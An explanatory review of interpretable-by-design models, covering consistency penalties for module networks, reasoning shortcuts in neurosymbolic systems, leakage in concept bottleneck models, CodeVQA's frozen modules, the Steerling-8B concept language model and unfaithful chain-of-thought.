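Labels for intermediate outputs worked well for text, but the rules that produce them cover only a few types of question. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) presents a way to train intermediate steps without knowing the correct output. Gupta, Singh and Gardner, who had all worked on the 2020 paper, wrote it with Dan Roth, who had worked on the 2019 text network.

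Their method relies on questions that share a step. "How many touchdowns were there?" and "How many yards was the longest touchdown?" have different answers, but both programs contain `find[touchdown]`. If both are about the same passage, that module should return the same thing each time. The method adds a penalty to the training when it doesn't:

`penalty = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)`

Here `p` and `q` are the module's distributions over the passage for the two questions. `KL(p ‖ q)` is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is the sum of `p × log(p/q)` over the words in the passage. Its value changes if `p` and `q` are swapped, so the penalty includes both `KL(p ‖ q)` and `KL(q ‖ p)`.

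Suppose a passage mentions two touchdowns. For the counting question, `find` puts 0.5 of its weight on each. For the other question, it puts 0.9 on the longer touchdown and 0.1 on the shorter one. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.51 + 0.37 = 0.88. The penalty would be 0 if the two distributions were identical.

The researchers found some pairs already in DROP, built others from templates, and produced more with a model that writes questions. The added questions don't need answers, because the penalty compares only the shared step.

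The penalty improved the faithfulness score from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better) and raised answer F1 from 70.3 to 73.5. Answers also improved on types of program that were absent from training. One module, `project`, which does the job of `relocate`, got slightly worse.

The scores in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* are not comparable with the 2020 ones, so a score of 13.0 doesn't mean this network was less faithful than the earlier one with 6.5. The two studies used different subsets of DROP and trained their networks differently. They also seem to have combined the scores differently, because the overall score in 2021 is higher than any single module's, which is impossible for an average.

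Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a module can return the same wrong output for both questions. This mattered in an experiment with questions about maximums, minimums and counts, where the network's faithfulness score was 110.4 without the penalty. Pairing only maximum and count questions improved it only slightly, to 99.2, while pairing all three types improved it to 25.9.

The smaller set of pairs still allows shortcuts. In a passage with three touchdowns, for example, `find` could return the longest touchdown and two irrelevant phrases with smaller numbers near them. `count` would correctly return three, `find-max-num` would pick the longest touchdown, and `find` would return the same output for both questions. A question about the shortest touchdown would expose the error, because `find-min-num` would pick one of the irrelevant phrases.

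Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, applied the same idea to programs. A parser trained only on answers can learn programs that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Gupta and colleagues encouraged the parser to translate a phrase shared by related sentences into the same piece of program. The method, combined with a program language designed to make this easier, improved on the best earlier result on Natural Language Visual Reasoning, the predecessor of NLVR2, by 10 percentage points.

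## What the result means for models that are interpretable by design

The 2020 image networks with the best and worst faithfulness scores ran the same gold programs. In both, `filter` received whatever `find` produced, as the program specified. Whether that output showed dogs, for example, depended on other things, such as what information each module received and what it was trained to do. In any model whose structure is meant to serve as its explanation, the structure determines which part feeds which, but not what each part's output means.

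A model's structure can still narrow the possible meanings of a module's output. Sum-count receives only probabilities, so it can't detect dogs from the image. But several meanings usually remain, and training on final answers may not favor the one the designers intended.

### Rules that allow several meanings

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem in systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. A network turns the input into named concepts, and fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training usually supplies only the correct answers, as it does for module networks. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the system learns the wrong meanings for the concepts but still gets the answers right. The review covers rule-based systems, so applying it to module networks is an analogy, though a close one.

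Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever either one is present, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops every time it should, so training doesn't penalize the mistake. Then the rule changes to let the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The car now drives on even when a pedestrian is present, because the network outputs only "red light".

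`filter[black](find[dogs])` has a similar symmetry. It multiplies two scores for each box, so the result would be the same if `find` scored blackness and `filter` scored dogs. Training penalizes the swap only when a program also uses `find[dogs]` by itself, for example to count all the dogs.

Even simple rules can allow many wrong meanings. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, consider a network with four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The rules are that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Either pair can be 0 and 3, with the other being 1 and 2, and each pair can come in either order. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid readings, of which one is correct. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two readings, because the first and fourth can still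 trade places. (The paper gives four, which is the number left if digits may repeat.)

Takemura and colleagues prove that rules can fix the intended meanings only if swapping two labels never turns one valid reading into another. Rules that pass this test can still allow unintended readings, because three or more labels can sometimes be cycled without breaking a rule. They provide an algorithm that searches for alternative readings, so a designer can check a set of rules before training.

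According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a system can recover the intended meanings depends on its rules, which cases the training data cover, what kinds of function the network can learn, and what the training objective rewards. The changes that Gardner and colleagues tried in 2020 fit this scheme quite well. Graph-count and hidden words limited what the modules could learn, and labels for intermediate outputs changed what training rewarded.

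Labels are the most direct remedy, and a few can go a long way if the network makes good use of them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave each concept a prototype, which is the average of the network's internal vectors for labeled examples of that concept. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype:

`probability of concept c = exp(−d_c²) / sum of exp(−d²) over all the alternatives`

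Here `d_c` is the distance from the image's vector to the prototype for `c`. If the only options are the digits 3 and 8, and their squared distances are 1 and 3 respectively, the probability of a 3 is about 0.88.

With one labeled example per concept, this method reached a concept F1 of 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a synthetic test that uses images of handwritten digits, compared with 4% for DeepProbLog, a standard system of this type. On Kand-Logic, another synthetic test, it reached 94%, compared with 25% for DeepProbLog.

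Both the prototypes and the labels matter. In an ordinary network, a labeled image directly corrects only the network's response to that image, and the training signal for all other images depends only on the rules. With prototypes, each update also depends on how close an image is to the labeled ones. This works best if images of the same concept have similar vectors, which is probably easier to achieve for handwritten digits than for safety pins and tongues in web photographs.

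### Concept values that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model learns from labels for its concepts as well as from final answers. A bird classifier might score "black wings" and a few dozen other attributes, then predict the species from those scores. The labels make it hard for the model to swap the meanings of two concepts, but a score can still contain information beyond its concept, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean that the wings are black, but the network could use the difference between them to signal the species.

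Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that standard training requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire image.

To measure leakage, they left some facts about the images out of the list of concepts. They then checked how much better a classifier could predict those facts when given the model's internal values as well as the correct concepts. They also built a model with a penalty on leakage. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value toward 3 if the concept is present and toward −3 if it is absent, and added noise blurs the small differences that remain.

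The clearest result came from MPI3D, a dataset where the task was to identify an object's shape. The standard model's internal values removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted fact, and the model identified 99.9% of the shapes. With the strongest penalty, the leakage fell to zero and accuracy fell to 24.9%. Both models predicted the concepts perfectly, so most of the standard model's success depended on information that the concepts didn't contain. Checking the predicted concepts against correct labels would not have revealed this.

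The researchers deliberately chose concepts on MPI3D that were insufficient for the task, so this is an extreme case. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, the strongest penalty reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%.

By analogy, the module-wise faithfulness score could miss leakage. Because its cutoff is 0.5, the score treats probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 alike. A module could use that difference to pass extra information to the next one without lowering the score.

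*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is often necessary, because real lists of concepts usually leave out something the task needs. A model can't reliably recognize reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabeled values identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost equally well.

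In this view, leakage is benign if the extra information covers what the concepts miss, and if the information about each concept stays in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the model to give the right answer when all its concept values were replaced with correct ones.

After the extra training, the named concepts kept much the same roles as in the model without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and the two lists shared 4.3 inputs on average. Lists from two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5, and without the extra training the overlap was 2.0. But this doesn't show that the named concepts account for most of a prediction, since hundreds of small weights on the unlabeled values can add up to more than five large ones.

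Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but argues it is still useful. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain the task either, and it is much less accurate. That seems right as long as users know the explanation is partial, because they will be misled if they take the named concepts as a complete explanation.

Users may also want a model's answer to improve when they correct a concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still give worse answers after a correction.

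They then trained models on CUB with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one by one, in 512 random orders. With the training method from the earlier defense, correcting all 50 helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model was at some point worse than it had been with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increased the error, which reduced that share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The setbacks were usually small, and the penalty made them smaller.

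They suggest this happens because a correction changes the concept but leaves the extra values unchanged. The final stage of the model then receives a combination that may never have occurred in training, and it may have learned to rely on the usual errors in the concepts. A `count` module that has adapted to the mistakes of `find` could fail in the same way if it received the correct boxes.

### Programs that call frozen models

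Sanjay Subramanian, a first author of the 2020 paper, later worked on a system whose modules can't adapt to one another. *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) presents CodeVQA, in which the language model Codex turns each question into a short Python program. The program calls models that are already trained, and nothing in the system learns from the task. The researchers wrote example programs for 50 questions from each dataset, and Codex receives a few of them with each new question.

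The programs can use three functions:

- `query(image, question)` answers a question about an image. It writes captions for relevant parts of the image, and a language model answers from the captions.
- `get_pos(image, text)` returns the point in the image that best matches a piece of text.
- `find_matching_image(images, text)` picks the image that best matches a piece of text.

Subramanian and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as evidence that it is hard to get interpretable outputs from the modules of earlier systems. They write that their own modules are "frozen and thus interpretable".

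Freezing the modules removes the cause of the 2020 failure, because a frozen module can't adapt to the others. Codex also writes the program without seeing the image, so it can't encode information about the image in the program.

But a frozen module can still be wrong. Subramanian and colleagues examined 100 questions that CodeVQA got wrong on COVR, a dataset of questions about sets of images. A question could have more than one source of error.

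| Source of error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant captions | 31 |
| Wrong answer from the question-answering model | 25 |
| Wrong image selected | 12 |
| Faulty program | 14 |
| Numerical error | 1 |
| Answer arguably correct | 14 |
| Reference answer unclear or wrong | 16 |

In the first three rows, the program described sensible steps but the modules carried them out badly. These failures are far more common than faulty programs.

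A function may also do less than its name suggests. `get_pos` returns the best match even if there is no good one, so it will give a position for a horse in a picture without horses. To answer "Is the carriage to the right of a horse?", the program has to check for a horse with `query` before it compares positions.

`query` is the most troublesome of the three because it can answer almost any question, which makes it a catch-all like `extract-answer` in the text network. If a program crashes, CodeVQA passes the original question to `query`, and the program then explains almost nothing. Unlike `extract-answer`, though, `query` doesn't reduce what the other modules learn, because none of them are being trained.

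The programs reached 50.7% accuracy on COVR, compared with 45.8% when every question was sent straight to the procedure behind `query`. On NLVR2 accuracy rose only from 63.4% to 64.0%, while a model fine-tuned on that dataset reached 83.1%. These results are for 2023 models, and better modules would presumably make fewer of the errors in the table.

### Named concepts inside a language model

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the team at Guide Labs built it. An automated system labeled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, including topics and tones of writing. Just before the model predicts a word, it splits its internal vector into three parts:

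`vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual`

The first part adds up one learned vector for each named concept, weighted by how active that concept is. The second does the same for a larger set of concepts that the model develops without labels. The third part, the residual, is whatever remains. Because the final layer is linear, the score of each candidate word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

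This arithmetic holds whatever the concepts mean. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model would calculate the concept's contribution correctly, but the name would describe it incompletely. They also warn that the residual could account for most of the prediction, which would leave the breakdown "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

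Several features of the training counteract this. The model learns from the concept labels and sometimes receives the correct concepts in place of its own, much as the modules of Aissa and colleagues sometimes received correct inputs. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual, so the model can't depend on it too heavily.

Madsen and colleagues check the result with a measure called concept contribution. It takes the size of each part's contribution to a word's score, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculates the share that doesn't come from the residual. That share includes unnamed concepts, so it can be much higher than the share from named concepts alone, though the two are easy to confuse. If the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, concept contribution is 7/8, or 87.5%, but the named concepts supply only 12.5%.

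Training can raise concept contribution without making the prediction easier to understand. The residual shrinks because the unnamed concepts learn to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts leave out, but that content is still unnamed. Madsen and colleagues report that concept contribution improves as models get larger, but that alone doesn't show that the named concepts account for more of the prediction.

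Like a catch-all module, the unnamed concepts and the residual can handle whatever the named concepts can't express. But the named concepts keep learning because, unlike the modules that `extract-answer` bypassed, they are always in use and have their own labels. A user can also see how much each part contributed to a given word, even if they can't interpret the unnamed part.

The reported drop in performance is modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. A cleaner test compared smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale.

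Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, are less optimistic about the loss in performance. In November they wrote that more interpretable models often perform worse, and that making up the difference would currently take impractically large models. The two views are partly about different methods. The work Barez and colleagues had in mind simplifies the connections throughout a network, while Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer in which only the last stage is made readable.

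Their paper is mainly about the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step with no mention of the change, so the written steps can't be how it reached the answer. The flexible `count` module compensated for bad steps in a similar way.

Barez and colleagues see models interpretable by design as one way forward. They say that such models do not guarantee faithful reasoning, but that their transparent computations let people identify spurious steps and see how they arise. The 2020 study illustrates both points. The modules often failed at their intended tasks, but each had its own output that Gardner and colleagues could check, though they still needed human labels to tell which modules were at fault.
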